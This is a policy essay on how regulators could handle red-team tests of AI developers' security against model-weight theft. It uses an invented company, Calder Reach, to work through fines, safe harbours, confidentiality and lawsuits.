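A company that expects a penalty for failing has a reason to choose an easier test. Nuclear plant operators disputed the NRC's attack plans when only grades were at stake, and companies facing a fine of several million euros would probably bargain much harder.

Suppose Calder Reach has one serious fault that it doesn't know about. A tough test has a 60% chance of finding it, and an easy test has a 10% chance. Both tests cost the same. Repairing the fault costs €3 million. If nobody finds it, there is a 5% chance of a theft that costs Calder Reach €200 million, so the average loss is €10 million.

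With no fine for failing, the tough test leads to an average cost of €5.8 million (60% of €3 million plus 40% of €10 million). The table gives the other results in millions of euros.

| Rule | Average cost with a tough test | Average cost with an easy test |
|---|---|---|
| No fine for failing | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| €10 million fine for failing | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Fine only for faults left open or hidden | 5.8 | 9.3 |
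| Same rule, but a theft costs Calder Reach only €40 million | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The tough test is the cheaper choice for Calder Reach if there is no fine for failing. The €10 million fine makes it the more expensive one, so managers who care only about money would choose testers who are likely to find nothing. This is the argument for punishing companies only for faults they leave open or hide. Calder Reach could then avoid the fine by repairing what the testers find, and the tough test would be cheaper again.

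The last row shows a case where that solution fails. If most of the harm from a theft falls on other people, such as the victims of a criminal who misuses the model, Calder Reach has less to gain from finding the fault. Since it must repair whatever it finds, it saves money by not looking very hard. A rule against unrepaired faults therefore needs a second rule that sets how hard the test must be, such as by requiring a minimum team size or an official's approval of the scope.

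The numbers are invented, and a company's security staff usually care about more than cost. But the head of security may need approval for a tougher test from the finance department, which would do these sums.

#### Catching hidden faults

A fine deters a company from hiding a fault only if someone might find out. If Calder Reach would save €3 million by hiding a fault, and the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine would have to exceed €30 million to make honesty cheaper on average. The EU's maximum fine for a company with less than €500 million in turnover is €15 million. With a fine of that size, the chance of discovery would have to be above 20%.

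Regulators can raise the chance of detecting a failure more easily than they can raise the maximum penalty. Testers could send a copy of their conclusions directly to an outside reviewer, so that managers can't quietly remove any. Staff can also report problems, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool.

The AI Office also needs people who can tell a serious fault from a trivial one. The leaders of the code's security drafting group wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and called for it to hire faster and be willing to compete for experts. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Judging a break-in test takes different skills, and the office could get help from the officials who oversee tests at banks.

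#### When a failed test deserves a penalty

If failure is never punished, a developer could fail every year, repairing the particular faults that the testers used without fixing their cause. Reports on UK bank tests describe similar basic weaknesses year after year, so repairs don't always lead to lasting improvement.

A regulator can act on poor security without fining a company for a single loss to testers. If testers steal the marker file by the same kind of route in three exercises, the regulator can treat that as a failure to fix the cause. If an amateur could copy the weights in an afternoon, the regulator should fine the company for the poor protection. The fine should be the same whether a tester, an auditor or a journalist discovered the weakness, so that the company gains nothing by avoiding tests.

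Deadlines need some flexibility. A company may need a year to redesign its storage, and a fine after four weeks would encourage a hasty repair or a dishonest severity rating. Under a rule like the NRC's on temporary protection, the company could take longer if it blocked the attack route in the meantime.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from a penalty if it meets certain conditions. The EU has partial versions. Signatories to the code agree that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission considers code commitments when it sets a fine. Companies that follow a harmonised European standard will be presumed to comply. None of these prevents the Commission from using a red-team report against the company that commissioned it.

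A stronger safe harbour for exercises could require the developer to:

- have an independent person approve the scope before the test;
- tell the regulator about urgent findings within a fixed number of days;
- block the dangerous route until a permanent repair is ready;
- pass a retest by someone who didn't make the repair.

Suppose Calder Reach's testers copy the marker file on 1 March. The company disconnects the route that day, tells the regulator within a week and passes a retest in May. Under this rule, the regulator couldn't fine the company for the weakness the testers found. If the route was open again in September, the protection would lapse.

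The condition on scope prevents a developer from commissioning an easy test, reporting two minor faults and claiming protection for everything the testers never looked at. The protection should also cover only the faults that the company reported.

Some victims' groups would reasonably object if a safe harbour stopped people from claiming compensation after a real theft. A legislature could avoid this by barring the regulator's fine but still allowing private claims, although some developers would then remain nervous about what they put in writing.

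### Confidentiality

Regulators need enough detail to judge an exercise, but each copy of the testers' report is another target for spies. Under the EU code, companies give the AI Office their model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions. Honest officials will follow the EU confidentiality rules that then apply to that information, but the rules don't stop someone from breaking into the office's computers.

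The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends Congress a public document and a non-public one, and asks Congress to limit access to the non-public one to people who need to know. An AI regulator could do the same, and its officials could read the most dangerous details on site.

Outside testers may also want to publish their findings. The code lets them keep control over publication, but only within existing confidentiality agreements, so a developer that writes the agreement can still prevent it. A fairer contract would let the testers publish a short statement after a fixed period that gives the developer time to make repairs.

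If a US agency carried out the exercise, national security law might require a US developer with European customers to withhold the results from the AI Office. European officials could then ask for a separate test by a commercial firm, which would be weaker but would produce results they could read.

### Lawsuits after a breach

After a real theft, customers, investors or other victims may sue the developer and ask the court to make it hand over past red-team reports. A report that described the thief's route two years earlier would badly damage the developer's case. But a report can also help the developer, for instance by showing that a strong team had tried and failed to get past the same defence.

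A company's lawyers may suggest commissioning the exercise themselves so they can argue that the report is confidential legal advice. This argument may fail if the company would have run the exercise anyway for ordinary security reasons. Also, if the lawyers limit who can read the findings, engineers may not get the details they need to make repairs.

Companies may respond by asking testers to write less down, so that there is less evidence for a future lawsuit, but a developer that does this could lose track of its own weaknesses. It would do better to record each decision and the reasons for it at the time. A record such as "We left this open until June because the replacement arrives in May, and we disconnected the link meanwhile" is much easier to defend than an unexplained gap.

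US federal courts generally don't let an injured person use repairs made after the injury as proof that a company was negligent, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Lawmakers could extend this rule to red-team findings when the developer fixed the flaws on time. Victims would lose some useful evidence, so the protection should apply only to the report. They could still prove the same facts from system logs or witnesses.

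The test can also cause harm. National Law Review's *AI Models Were Asked To Solve The Test* (2026), which discusses the Hugging Face breach, advises organisations to work out who is responsible if a test turns into a real incident. The same question arises if Calder Reach's testers crash another tenant's servers in the rented data centre. The contract should state who pays, and both Calder Reach and the testing firm should check that their insurance covers authorised attacks. Calder Reach's permission doesn't bind the other tenant, who could still sue both companies.
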